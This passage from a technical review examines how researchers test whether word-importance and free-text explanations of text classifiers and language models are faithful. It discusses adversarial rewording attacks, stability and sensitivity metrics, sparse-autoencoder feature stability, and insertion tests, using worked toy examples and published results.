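When the attack replaced 10% of the words, it found a rewording that shared no selected words with the original for 31.8% of the sentences. When it replaced 20%, it found one for 50.5%. The average overlap, on a scale where 1 means identical selections, was 0.32 at 10% and 0.18 at 20%. The attack was somewhat less effective on a second task, where the model judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another and selects 40% of the words. Overlap there was between 0.43 and 0.52 at 10%, and between 0.37 and 0.43 at 20%.

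If two selections have no words in common, the second stage must have used different evidence for each. One such pair refutes the general rule that similar texts with the same class involve the same reasoning.

It is harder to tell how much the reasoning changed, because the first stage takes the whole text as input. Suppose a reviewer calls a movie "great" and adds that they "liked" it. The first stage might detect praise in both places, then pass on "great" for one version of the text and "liked" for the other. The selections would have nothing in common, even though the classifier as a whole had responded to the same praise. The selections could also match while the reasoning differs, since the second stage could use the same words differently in two texts. Ju and colleagues say that similar selections are necessary but not sufficient for similar reasoning, but the "great" and "liked"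 example suggests that they may not be necessary.

The percentages also depend on the set-up. Sentences in this collection average about 19 words, so a typical selection has only four, and "no overlap" then means that only four words changed. A classifier that has to choose a few words may also switch words more readily than an ordinary BERT, which can use the whole sentence. Many of TextFooler's substitutions change the meaning, and different reasoning may be appropriate when they do.

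When Burger and colleagues reran LIME on the same text and classifier, the explainer alone caused the difference between explanations. Ju and colleagues' objection therefore applies only to the additional change that comes from rewording.

### Stricter definitions of "similar"

If the same class is too weak a requirement, one remedy is to require similar output scores as well. Yin and colleagues do this in their stability test. They replace at most four words with synonyms and allow the probability of the predicted class to change by at most 0.1 for BERT and 0.2 for the BiLSTM. Within those limits, they look for the rewording that most changes the ranking of the words, and report the rank correlation between the two explanations. These are the results for BERT, where higher is better:

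| Explainer | Film-review sentences | Yelp | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | −0.343 | −0.254 | −0.392 |
| LIME | 0.458 | 0.002 | 0.115 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.604 | 0.662 | 0.609 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.729 | 0.793 | 0.761 |
| Plain gradient | 0.850 | 0.798 | 0.843 |
| VaPGD | 0.853 | 0.832 | 0.869 |

A random ranking scores below zero because the search picks the worst of many random outcomes. The same effect lowers LIME's score, because LIME draws new random samples for each reworded text and the search can select the text whose samples produce the most different explanation. Yin and colleagues used at most 800 samples for LIME, fewer than Burger and colleagues considered adequate. LIME's poor stability is therefore partly noise. Despite that instability, it had the best comprehensiveness of any explainer on all three datasets.

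A high stability score does not establish that an explanation is faithful either. An explainer that always ranked words from left to right would have perfect stability but reveal nothing about the classifier. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that low stability may come from the model or the explainer, and that separating the two needs further analysis.

Ju and colleagues also suggest testing explainers on models that resist adversarial examples and excluding low-confidence predictions. In one example from Sinha and colleagues, the attack turned "a sometimes tedious film" into "a occasionally exasperating flick". The classifier still called it negative, but its confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.57, so a confidence rule would sensibly exclude that pair.

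RoBERTa's average confidence stayed at 0.98 even after four words had changed, but with up to 10% of the words replaced, the correlation between its integrated-gradients explanations before and after the changes was only 0.64, about the same as DistilBERT's. Explanations were also less stable than DistilBERT's for a BERT that Sinha and colleagues had trained to resist attack using TextFooler's adversarial examples. Its correlation was 0.53 on film reviews and 0.38 on news, compared with 0.65 and 0.81 for DistilBERT. They report no figures for the same BERT without that training, so the comparison is imperfect. But adversarial training rewards a model for keeping the right class, which it can do while relying on different words.

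Confidence is also a poor measure of how close two scores are, because near 1 the probability barely changes even when the score changes a lot. In the toy classifier, a sum of 3 gives a probability of 0.95 and a sum of 30 gives almost exactly 1. The two probabilities are within a limit of 0.1 of each other, although one sum is ten times the other.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, avoid this problem by comparing the raw scores from which a network computes its probabilities. They count an input x̃ as similar to *x* if

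|F(x) − F(x̃)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x̃‖ ≤ ρ,

where F is the raw score of the predicted class and δ and ρ are fixed limits. For each input, they train a network to generate similar ones, then average the distance between the explanations. The aim is to judge the explainer separately from the weaknesses of the model.

They tested this only on images: handwritten digits, small colour photographs and chest X-rays. For each, they trained a good classifier and a poor one, such as digit classifiers with 99% and 69% accuracy. Their measure ranked the explainers in the same order for both classifiers, while earlier robustness measures ranked them differently. They take this as a sign that their measure depends on the explainer and not on how well the classifier has learned.

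That conclusion seems premature. The definition compares explanations without putting them on a common scale, so an explainer whose scores were all ten times smaller would look ten times more robust on every network. The limit on the output is also loose, because Kiourti and colleagues chose a large δ to cover as many similar images as possible. The generated images they show use a δ of 5. In the toy classifier, a change of 5 in the sum can raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.99.

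A tighter limit would exclude more bad comparisons, but even identical scores do not guarantee similar reasoning. The third toy classifier gives its two sentences exactly the same score but uses different words for each. A network can arrive at the same score in many ways, so we would have to look inside it to find out whether the reasoning changed.

### The same problem inside language models

Examining a model's internal activity usually requires another explainer. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that reconstructs the internal activity of a language model from a small number of active "features", which researchers label by the texts that activate them. A transcoder does something similar for the output of one part of a layer. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tests whether the features stay the same when a sentence is reworded. In its opening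 example, a minor change of wording replaces features about growing a pathogen with features about workplace culture.

They tested five families of small open models with three levels of rewording: a synonym for one word, synonyms for all the content words before a chosen word, and a full paraphrase by a language model. They then compared the 20 most active features before and after, dividing the number of shared features by the number of distinct features in the two lists. These are the averages across layers for three of the models' autoencoders:

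| Model | One synonym | Many synonyms | Full paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

A score of 0.37 means that the two lists share about 11 of each list's 20 features, and 0.13 means they share fewer than five. Ladner and Althoff first present this as evidence that interpretations based on such features are fragile. But they add that the language model may behave differently on the reworded text, and that we should expect only a robust model to keep the same features. GPT-2 is not robust in this sense, because its prediction of the next word changed for 21% of the one-synonym rewordings. In those cases, a change in the features may be correct.

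They went further than the attacks on word scores by measuring the autoencoder's error separately. They retrained the autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2 to follow the model's activity on both ordinary and altered inputs, which lowered the proven upper limit on its error by about 90%. But they could still guarantee the survival of only two or three of the top 20 features. Because the retrained autoencoder followed GPT-2 much more closely, they attribute the remaining instability to GPT-2.

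That is a reasonable inference, but two or three is a guaranteed minimum, and the real number may be higher. A small reconstruction error shows only that the features add up to the right activity. Ladner and Althoff cite work by Paulo and Belrose in which autoencoders trained on the same model and data learned different features. An accurate reconstruction can therefore still divide the activity in a way the model does not.

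## Comparing explanations before and after an adversarial flip

Manna and Sett search for a small edit that changes the predicted class, then measure how much the explanation changes with it. An explainer does badly on this test if it gives nearly the same explanation for the original and edited texts. An explanation attack, by contrast, keeps the predicted class and tries to change the explanation.

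### From a changed class to changed reasoning

People use explainers to decide how much to trust a classifier. Classifiers are easy to fool as well as hard to interpret, so Manna and Sett argue that a faithful explainer has to expose these weaknesses. They think faithful explanations are needed most when an attack has made the model misbehave.

Their argument has two steps. If two very similar texts get different classes, the classifier must have reasoned about them differently. A faithful explanation reflects the reasoning, so it has to differ as well. For a text *x* and an adversarial example *x′*, they define an explainer's adversarial sensitivity as

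d(W(x), W(x′)),

where W(x) is the explainer's list of word scores for *x*, and *d* is a measure of distance. They average this over all the pairs that an attack finds, and higher is better. They regard sensitivity as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, so the test can reject an explainer but cannot certify one.

The first step assumes that similar decisions go with similar reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg described this assumption and inferred from it that explanations of dissimilar decisions should be dissimilar. But they were describing what researchers take for granted, and they left the merits of the assumption for later discussion. They also thought the assumption was more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, because one bad case can disprove it, while proving it would require checking a very large number of texts.

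The assumption's weak point is the word "decision", which could mean either a score or the class assigned from it. Suppose an examiner adds up marks in the same way for every essay, and the pass mark is 50. An essay with 51 marks passes and one with 49 fails, although the examiner's reasoning was the same. If the decision is the mark rather than the pass or fail, the two decisions are similar, and the assumption gives no reason to expect different reasoning. A classifier also turns a score into a class at a threshold, so a changed class doesn't by itself show that much else changed.

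### Three attacks and one distance

Manna and Sett find their pairs with three separate attacks, none of which alters function words.

The first attack follows TextFooler in replacing words with near-synonyms. The second misspells words. It ranks words by the effect of replacing each with the symbol for an unknown word, limits how many characters can change, and checks the result with a sentence encoder. The third changes names, places and numbers, once per text. It comes from CheckList, a collection of behavioural tests for language models, and is based on the idea that such details should not affect the prediction.

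Only the synonym attack is meant to produce adversarial paraphrases. A misspelling doesn't reword the text, and a new name or number changes the text's meaning, though usually not its correct label. Manna and Sett left back-translation and whole-sentence paraphrasing for later work.

They also avoided attacks that use the classifier's gradients, because several of the explainers use gradients too and such attacks might favour those explainers.

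An altered text counts only if the classifier gives its new class a probability of at least 70%. This rule is meant to exclude out-of-distribution inputs, on which a classifier is often less confident. It does so unreliably, because classifiers can also be confident about nonsense, as Feng and colleagues found with one-word questions. It does exclude texts that barely cross the decision threshold.

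To compare the two explanations, Manna and Sett use

d = (1 − τ)/2,

where τ is a rank correlation. It is 1 if both explanations put the words in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite, so *d* runs from 0 to 1. When there are no ties, *d* is the share of word pairs that change order. BERT splits rare words into pieces, so a misspelling can change the number of items in the list. They therefore chose a version of τ that can handle ties and missing items. They rejected rank-biased overlap, the measure Burger and colleagues had used, because it needs a setting for how far down a list a reader is likely to look, and they wanted no human element in a test of faithfulness.

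### Results for six explainers

The experiments used BERT and DistilBERT on three datasets: SST-2 (film-review sentences in two classes), AG News (four topics), and tweets labelled as hateful or not. The explanations came from ferret, a software package that runs several explainers on the same text.

Two of the six explainers need a note on names. "Integrated Gradient × Input" in the study is the full method of Sundararajan and colleagues, called integrated gradients below. "Integrated Gradient" leaves out the final multiplication by the distance travelled, so it is called the averaged gradient here. These are the average distances for BERT:

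| Explainer | SST-2: synonyms | Misspellings | Names and numbers | AG News: synonyms | Misspellings | Names and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| SHAP | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Gradient × input | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Averaged gradient | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
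| Plain gradient | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

The results for DistilBERT were much the same. Manna and Sett conclude that the plain and averaged gradients are not sensitive enough and that the other four methods do better.

For BERT on SST-2, they also combined the three attacks into one ranking of the explainers, using a voting rule that picks the order with the least total disagreement with the separate rankings. They did the same for the erasure tests:

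| Explainer | Adversarial sensitivity | Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | Correlation with leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient × input | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Averaged gradient | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Plain gradient | 6 | 4 | 3 |

Combining all three erasure scores ranks the explainers in the same order as comprehensiveness and sufficiency alone. Manna and Sett stress that adversarial sensitivity changes every explainer's rank, but it still agrees with the combined erasure ranking on which explainer is better in 11 of the 15 pairs formed by the six explainers. The other four pairs all involve either the plain gradient or integrated gradients.

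Comprehensiveness and adversarial sensitivity scores can differ sharply. For DistilBERT on SST-2, gradient × input had the lowest comprehensiveness of the six explanation methods (0.17), less than half that of the plain gradient (0.37). Under synonym attacks, however, gradient × input had an adversarial sensitivity of 0.71, compared with 0.18 for the plain gradient.

### The toy sentence, scored two ways

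When "film" replaces "movie" in the toy sentence, the new prediction has a probability of 0.73, so the pair would pass the 70% filter. The classifier only adds up fixed weights, so we know exactly what a faithful explanation should contain. But we can write it in two ways after the flip, depending on which class the scores are meant to support:

| | slow | but | charming | movie / film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
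| Before, towards "positive" | −9 | 0 | +11 | −1 |
| After, towards "positive" | −9 | 0 | +11 | −3 |
| After, towards "negative" | +9 | 0 | −11 | +3 |

If both explanations are scored towards "positive", they both rank the words in the order "charming", "but", "movie" (or "film"), "slow". No pair of words changes order, so *d* = 0, the worst possible result. If each explanation is instead scored towards the class predicted for its own text, the second order becomes "slow", "film", "but", "charming", which reverses every pair and gives *d* = 1, the best possible result.

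The classifier applied the same weights to both texts, and both versions of the explanation show them correctly. So a perfectly faithful explanation can fail the test, and whether it fails may depend on a sign convention.

Scoring words towards the predicted class doesn't fix the test in general. In the second toy classifier, only the noun has any weight. "Movie" supports "positive" with a score of 1 before the flip, and "film" supports "negative" with a score of 1 after it. The last word has the only non-zero score both times, so a faithful explanation gets *d* = 0 under this convention. A high *d* therefore isn't necessary for faithfulness.

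An explainer can also get the highest score while ignoring the classifier's reasoning. Suppose it lists the words of a text alphabetically when the prediction is "positive" and in reverse when it is "negative". If an attack flips the prediction by misspelling a word without changing its place in alphabetical order, *d* is 1. Manna and Sett accept that bad explainers may pass, but this one would score higher than all six of theirs.

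Both conventions answer reasonable questions. An explanation of why the second text was classified as "negative" should identify "slow" and "film", so an explanation scored towards the predicted class has to change. But it changes because the question is different, rather than because the explainer has detected something about the classifier.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that tests of faithfulness often disagree because they treat the same explanation as making different claims, and that whoever picks a test has to justify the claim. In the tests they analyse, the explained class stays fixed when the input changes. They also require each comparison to be judged by the model's scores on the two inputs. The distance *d* would not meet that condition, since it compares one explanation with another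 and uses the classifier only to find the pairs, so the score reflects little of the classifier's behaviour. Shanklin and colleagues don't discuss adversarial sensitivity, and they say that some other tests need a broader framework than theirs, so their argument doesn't show that the test is invalid.

### Whether the sign explains the results

Manna and Sett define a word's score as its importance for the predicted class, but they do not report which class they gave to the ferret package. *Explaining*, a guide to the package, describes each score as the word's contribution to a target class that the user chooses. If the user does not choose a class, ferret scores the words for class 1.

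In ferret, the plain gradient also differs from the other explainers in having no negative scores. Ferret computes it with a function in Captum, a library of attribution methods, that returns absolute values by default, and then adds these up for each word. The scores of gradient × input, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients keep their signs. Captum's documentation for *Input X Gradient*, the function behind gradient × input, lists no absolute-value option.

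This difference could account for much of the results table. In a two-class problem, evidence for one class is evidence against the other, so signed scores nearly reverse when the explained class switches, while unsigned scores barely change. On SST-2, when only a name or number changed, the four explainers with signed and reasonably informative scores (LIME, SHAP, gradient × input and integrated gradients) scored between 0.80 and 0.86 on the two models. The plain gradient scored 0.07 and 0.04. Taken literally, the signed results mean that changing one name or number reversed the order of more than 80% of the word pairs.

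This explanation is an inference, but several other patterns in the data fit it. On SST-2, all four signed explainers scored higher for changes to names and numbers than for synonyms or misspellings, even though changing a name disturbs a sentence less than replacing several content words and would be expected to change the reasoning less. A sign reversal would produce this pattern, because it sets *d* close to 1 and any further disturbance pulls it back towards 0.5. For BERT on tweets, however, gradient × input and integrated gradients scored about the same for all three attacks.

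AG News has four topics, so evidence for "business" is not simply evidence against "world", and switching the explained class should reverse the scores less completely than on SST-2. With BERT, for names and numbers, LIME fell from 0.86 on SST-2 to 0.68 on AG News, and integrated gradients fell from 0.85 to 0.56. The plain gradient rose from 0.04 to 0.14, which also fits, because the gradients for two of four topics need not be mirror images and their absolute values can differ. Manna and Sett noticed that every explainer except the plain gradient dropped on AG News, but they gave no reason.

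The erasure results suggest that the software was not left on its default class. Comprehensiveness measures how far the probability of the explained class falls, so it cannot exceed that probability. AG News has four topics of equal size, so if every item had been scored for one fixed topic, that topic's average probability, and therefore the average comprehensiveness, could hardly have been much above 0.25. LIME's average comprehensiveness was 0.68 with DistilBERT and 0.72 with BERT, so the explained class must usually have been the predicted one, at least in the erasure tests. The adversarial tests probably used the same setting.

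The reversal in the signed explainers' scores might instead be real. A network's response to one word depends on the others, so a new name might change how it treats the whole sentence, and the plain gradient would not show the reversal. But if every word took on a new role, one would expect the sizes of the scores to change along with their signs, and the plain gradient, which measures only size, barely changed.

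Rerunning the test with one fixed class would show whether the published scores used the predicted class. LIME and SHAP explain probabilities, and in a two-class problem these add up to 1. Switching the explained class therefore reverses every sign and changes *d* to 1 − *d*, apart from sampling noise. If the published scores used the predicted class, LIME's score would change from 0.86 to about 0.14 in the rerun.

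The same conversion, which is only approximate for the gradient methods, would almost reverse the ranking of the explainers. For BERT on SST-2 with synonyms, the averaged gradient would rank first with 0.47. Integrated gradients, first in the published ranking, would drop to fifth with 0.24, and the plain gradient would still rank last with 0.17.

### Missing baselines and weak pairs

An explainer that produced random scores would get about 0.5, because two unrelated rankings disagree on half of all word pairs. The averaged gradient scored between 0.50 and 0.58 in every combination of model, dataset and attack. Manna and Sett call its sensitivity moderate and notably consistent, but random scores would be just as consistent. Its correlation with leave-one-out was between −0.04 and 0.00 on the three datasets, which also suggests that its rankings contain little information. It still scored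 well above the plain gradient on this test, although the plain gradient did better on nearly all the erasure scores. For BERT on AG News with misspellings, even the best explainers reached only 0.54.

The study also doesn't control for the edit. An explanation can change because the predicted class changed, because the words changed, or because LIME and SHAP drew new random samples. Sinha and colleagues found that random rewordings changed explanations considerably even when the predicted class stayed the same. Without comparing edits that flip the prediction with similar edits that don't, nobody can tell how much of *d* is due to the flip.

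Two of the attacks also share a mechanism with some of the explainers. The synonym attack starts with the words whose deletion affects the prediction most, and the misspelling attack with those whose replacement by an unknown symbol affects it most. LIME and SHAP also score words by hiding them, so these attacks tend to replace the words that LIME and SHAP rank highest. Manna and Sett consider their test unbiased because modern explainers do not use such crude rankings. That seems too generous, since they excluded gradient attacks because of a similar overlap. But the shared mechanism cannot explain the highest scores, which came from changed names and numbers.

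Many of the synonym pairs are probably not paraphrases, because the attack accepted replacement words with a similarity of 0.5, far below the minimum that Morris and colleagues derived from human ratings. When the two texts in a pair differ in sentiment, it is safer to infer from a changed prediction that the classifier's reasoning changed, but the pair no longer tests whether an explainer can expose a classifier that harmless edits have fooled.

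The tweet classifiers are an odd choice for this purpose. Their accuracy before any attack was 51.7% and 54.3%, close to chance for two classes. The results still have some value, because an explanation can be faithful to a bad classifier. But fooling a model that is already wrong almost half the time means little, and its explanations may not resemble those of a classifier that anyone would use.

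The names-and-numbers results come from very few successful attacks. The two models' reported accuracies on SST-2 are 99.6% and 99.4% after this attack, compared with 91.5% and 92.4% before it. Since an attack cannot make a classifier more accurate, the later figures are probably the share of attacked sentences that kept their class, which would mean that about half a percent of attacks succeeded. The standard SST-2 validation set has 872 sentences, so if that set was used, the averages for the two models come from roughly three and five pairs. This also weakens the evidence for the sign explanation, because the most striking numbers come from this attack. The other two attacks succeeded far more often, and the same four explainers still scored between 0.63 and 0.77 on SST-2 under those attacks.

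### What can be said for the test

Adversarial sensitivity avoids some problems with erasure tests, because a sentence with one synonym changed looks more like the classifier's training data than one with half its words missing. Human studies partly support this. Jin and colleagues found that judges rated TextFooler's sentences about as grammatical as the originals. When Morris and colleagues mixed real film-review sentences with altered ones, people told them apart 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The altered sentences are not fully natural, but people often mistake them for real ones.

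Unlike erasure tests, this test also doesn't assume that words contribute independently. Manna and Sett offer it as one of several tests meant mainly to reject unfaithful explainers, and they want explainers to do well across different kinds of attack. The test takes more computation than erasure, but all their experiments took only about 18 hours.

These advantages concern the choice of texts, and the objections weaken them less than they weaken the scoring. The claim that the test rejects bad explainers is harder to defend, because the toy classifiers show that the test can also reject a correct explanation. The plain gradient may well be a poor explanation, since its scores have no signs and so don't tell users whether a word counted for or against the prediction. But anyone can see this without attacking the classifier.

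Better controls could show whether explanations change in any way beyond their sign when the prediction flips. The simplest is to report results for both a fixed class and the predicted class, alongside scores for random rankings and for a sham explainer that simply reverses its ranking when the predicted class changes. If an explainer scores no better than the sham, the results show only that its output depends on the predicted class.

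Controlling for the edit would take little extra work, because an attack already tries many replacements that don't flip the prediction. Researchers could choose from these texts ones with edits as large as the edit that caused the flip, explain them too, and compare the distances. Running LIME and SHAP several times on the same text would show how much of the distance is sampling noise. Choosing the words to attack at random would remove the overlap with deletion.

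Stricter similarity limits would make the pairs more convincing but would produce fewer flips. From 9,595 film-review sentences, Morris and colleagues obtained 7,382 adversarial examples with TextFooler and 825 with their stricter version. Several hundred pairs are still enough for a stable average.

Even with these controls, the distance between correct explanations would not always be large. In the toy classifier, the correct change towards "positive" is a drop of 2 in the score of one word. A better test would check whether an explanation changed by the right amount in the right place, which requires knowing what the classifier did.

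### Using word importance to detect attacked texts

Whether an explainer reveals an attack is easier to test directly. Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, use word importance to detect texts that someone has altered to fool a classifier. Their detector, presented at the AAAI conference, works in four steps:

1. Rank the words of the text by importance.
2. Mask each of the top 20 words in turn.
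3. Measure how far each mask moves the network's internal representation of the whole text.
4. Pass the importance scores and these movements, in the order of the text, to a small network that has learned to separate attacked texts from ordinary ones.

The experiments compared the plain gradient, two methods based on attention, and a random choice of words. The gradient method scores each word by the length of its gradient, so the scores have no sign. The tests covered RoBERTa and DeBERTa (a related model), three datasets and three attacks. Averaged over these 18 combinations, the detector was right 88.5% of the time with the gradient ranking and 77.5% with random words. The gradient version's lowest accuracy was 75.5%, with DeBERTa on long film reviews.

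The gradient was also the best of the four rankings at finding the words the attack had changed. On Yelp reviews with one to six changed words, its 20 top-ranked words included more than 80% of the changed ones. So an unsigned gradient was the most useful of the four for exposing attacks, even though that kind of explainer came last under adversarial sensitivity. Tuck and Verma did not test LIME or SHAP, which might have done better.

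A detector can find the changed words without explaining the prediction. In "slow but charming film", it should point to "film", the changed word, even though two other words have larger weights. This doesn't matter for detection, because Tuck and Verma can judge the detector by whether it catches attacks.

The importance ranking also contributes less than the idea behind the method suggests. Masking the words ranked highest by gradient moved the representation 1.93 times as far in attacked texts as in ordinary ones, but masking random words gave nearly the same ratio, 1.88. Attacked texts seem to be unstable throughout, not just at their most important words. Across the 24 configurations for each attack, better rankings of the changed words went with better detection for the two word-replacement attacks (correlations of 0.66 and 0.52), but not for misspellings (−0.10). When a detector trained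 only on misspellings was tested on one of the word-replacement attacks, its F1 score, which balances missed attacks against false alarms, fell from 0.94 to 0.65.

Tuck and Verma trained and tested the detector only on attacks that fooled the classifier. The detector may therefore be responding to unusual synonyms and misspellings rather than to the flip. Testing it on attacks that failed would show whether this is so.

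## Flip tests for explanations that language models write

A language model can classify a text and then explain its decision in a sentence or two. A free-text explanation has no word scores, so there are no rankings to compare before and after a flip. It is also hard to test the explanation by deleting the important words, because it may not name any. For example, a model that called "slow but charming movie" positive might explain that "the reviewer enjoyed it despite the pace", which shares no words with the text.

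### The insertion test

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) check whether an explanation mentions a particular word, which is easy to verify. They insert a word or short phrase into the input and run the model again. If the predicted class changes, they look for the inserted words in the explanation of the new prediction. If none appear, they count the explanation as unfaithful, because the insertion changed the prediction and the explanation should mention it.

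In one example, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The first describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument in a symphony. The second is "A tall person in a suit", and the model answers "neutral". When the second sentence becomes "A tall person in a blue suit", the model answers "contradiction" and explains that "A man is not a tall person." The explanation fails because it is about height, but adding "blue" caused the change.

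The experiments used T5-base, a small language model that is now of historical interest. Some insertions were random adjectives and adverbs, and others came from a second network trained to find words that change the prediction. These are the results for the set-up with the most unfaithful explanations on each task:

| Task | Texts with a flip | Flips left unexplained | Unfaithful, out of all texts |
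|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two sentences (e-SNLI) | 67% | 55% | 37% |
| Common-sense questions (CoS-E) | 67% | 88% | 59% |
| Spotting the absurd sentence (ComVE) | 62% | 84% | 52% |

The last column is the product of the other two, so a more thorough search raises it. With random words alone, the same e-SNLI set-up had flips on only 35% of texts, and the unfaithful share was 20%. Atanasova and colleagues warn against reading these totals as overall rates of unfaithfulness.

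*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis, includes a method first published in 2025 that feeds a model's most important input words back into it while it writes the explanation. With T5-large, the best version lowered the unfaithful share from 17.7% to 10.1% on e-SNLI and from 69.0% to 57.5% on ComVE. On e-SNLI, most of the improvement came from explanations that mentioned the inserted word more often. On ComVE, the share of flips left unexplained barely changed, from 92% to 91%. Dividing the unfaithful shares on ComVE by these figures suggests that the share of texts with a flip fell from about 75% to 63%, so most of the gain there came from the classifier being harder to flip.

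Most versions of the test check whether the explanation contains the exact inserted word, which penalises explanations that use a synonym. Atanasova and colleagues checked 800 cases by hand and found no synonyms, but newer models paraphrase more freely. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses a GPT model to write the insertions but still searches for the exact word. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) instead removes an object from an image and uses a language model to judge whether either explanation, from before or after the removal, mentions the object. In a manual check of 141 cases, 92% of these judgements were right.

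### Unchanged classes and changed meanings

Suppose the toy classifier also assigns the word "old" a weight of −3. Inserting "old" into "slow but charming movie" lowers the sum from +1 to −2 and flips the prediction, so an explanation of the new prediction has to mention it. Inserting it into "charming movie" lowers the sum from 10 to 7, and the prediction stays positive. The word has the same weight in both texts, but it doesn't change the class in the second, so a reasonable explanation could mention it or leave it out. Sun therefore treats an unchanged class as no evidence for or against faithfulness.

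An inserted word usually changes the meaning, so the new text is not a paraphrase. A blue suit conflicts with a black one, so "contradiction" is a sensible answer to the altered example. The test is still valid because the flip only has to show that the word affected the prediction. But a model can fail the test even when its new answer is sensible.

Some insertions come closer to a harmless edit. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an older man sweeps the ground while someone else enters a building. The model Qwen 2.5 72B had to decide whether this implies that the man is outdoors. It answered "neutral" with 99.8% probability and explained that he might be sweeping inside. After "building" became "greyish building", it gave "entailment" (meaning yes) a probability of 93.8% and explained that sweeping the ground implies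 being outdoors. The explanations use the same fact to support different answers, and neither would lead a reader to suspect that the building's colour affected the answer.

A true paraphrase would make the test even harder. A faithful explanation of why the toy classifier calls "slow but charming film" negative would have to mention that the reviewer wrote "film" instead of "movie", which hardly anyone would think of as a reason.

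Atanasova and colleagues also acknowledge that an insertion might change the prediction indirectly, by shifting the model's focus to other words. They expect this to be rare and think the explanation should mention the insertion anyway. Mentioning it is reasonable if the reader wants to know what changed the decision, but less so if the explanation is supposed to list the words the model relied on.

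### Comparing mentions with changes in probability

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) points out two weaknesses in the insertion test. A model can pass perfectly by repeating its whole input as the explanation, and the test registers only whether the prediction flips, not how much its probability changes.

They therefore measure how far each insertion moves the probabilities,

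TVD = ½ Σ |P(c) − Q(c)|,

where P(c) and Q(c) are the probabilities of class *c* before and after, and the sum runs over all classes. TVD stands for total variation distance. For "old" in "slow but charming movie", it is 0.61. Across many insertions, including those that leave the class unchanged, they calculate the correlation between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. Repeating the input no longer helps, because the explanation then mentions every word, whether or not it mattered.

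The two tests can rank tasks very differently. These are the results for Llama 2 70B when it answered first and explained afterwards:

| Task | Insertion test: flips left unexplained | Correlation with TVD |
|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions (ECQA) | 24% | 0.08 |
| e-SNLI | 29% | 0.41 |
| ComVE | 70% | 0.17 |

ECQA scores best on the insertion test but worst on the correlation. Its explanations are long and repeat much of the question, so they mention most inserted words regardless of how those words affect the prediction.

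This repair uses probabilities and also compares insertions that mattered with insertions that didn't. The later study by Siegel and colleagues separates the effects of these two changes. Across 75 models, a correlation based only on flips and mentions predicted 92% of the variation in the full score, compared with 9% for the original insertion test. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the comparison, which is useful because companies do not always reveal their models' probabilities.

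Correlation has a weakness of its own when flips are rare. Let *h* be the share of flip-causing insertions that the explanations mention, *m* the share of other insertions they mention, and *k* the number of flips divided by the number of non-flips. The flip-only correlation is

√k (h − m) / √[(hk + m)((1 − h)k + 1 − m)].

Suppose a wordy model's explanations mention 80% of the insertions that flip its prediction and 20% of the others, while a terse model's mention 40% and 2%. If half of all insertions flip the prediction, the wordy model scores 0.60 and the terse one 0.47. On ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions flipped the prediction of Qwen 2.5 72B. At that rate, the wordy model would score 0.17 and the terse one 0.28, even though each would still mention the same percentage of each kind of insertion.

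Siegel and colleagues therefore ask each model for explanations of several lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and plot *h* against *m*. The area under the curve is 0.5 for explanations that carry no information about which insertions mattered, and it does not depend on how often flips occur. Larger models scored higher than smaller ones from the same family. This result may not carry over to models whose real reasons people would reject, because the tasks all involved common sense, where a capable model's real reasons are likely to be acceptable to people.

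Sun also adapts the correlation to explanations of a model's uncertainty in fact-checking, replacing TVD with the change in uncertainty. When three models were simply asked to explain their uncertainty, the correlations on two datasets ranged from −0.13 to −0.03, so the explanations mentioned influential words slightly less often than other words. Pointing the models to the passages that agreed or conflicted, and steering their attention towards them, raised the correlations to between 0.02 and 0.10, but the link between a word's influence and whether the explanation mentioned it was still weak.

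### Faithfulness or self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that none of these tests measures faithfulness. The tests compare a model's outputs with one another, but faithfulness concerns the process that produced them. A network might use some of its parameters to choose the class and quite different ones to write the explanation, and the explanation could still agree with the class. They call this agreement self-consistency and consider it necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

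Their alternative calculates SHAP scores for how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then measures how well the two sets of scores match. This needs no insertions. They compared it with existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks. The tests often gave conflicting results for the same model, and the new measure's results were closest to those of the insertion test.

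Parcalabescu and Frank do not claim that their own measure captures faithfulness either. It gets closer to how the model uses its input, but SHAP hides parts of the text, which raises the usual doubts about out-of-distribution inputs. The two sets of scores could also differ even when the explanation is faithful, since the model may need words that had no bearing on the class to write a grammatical sentence.

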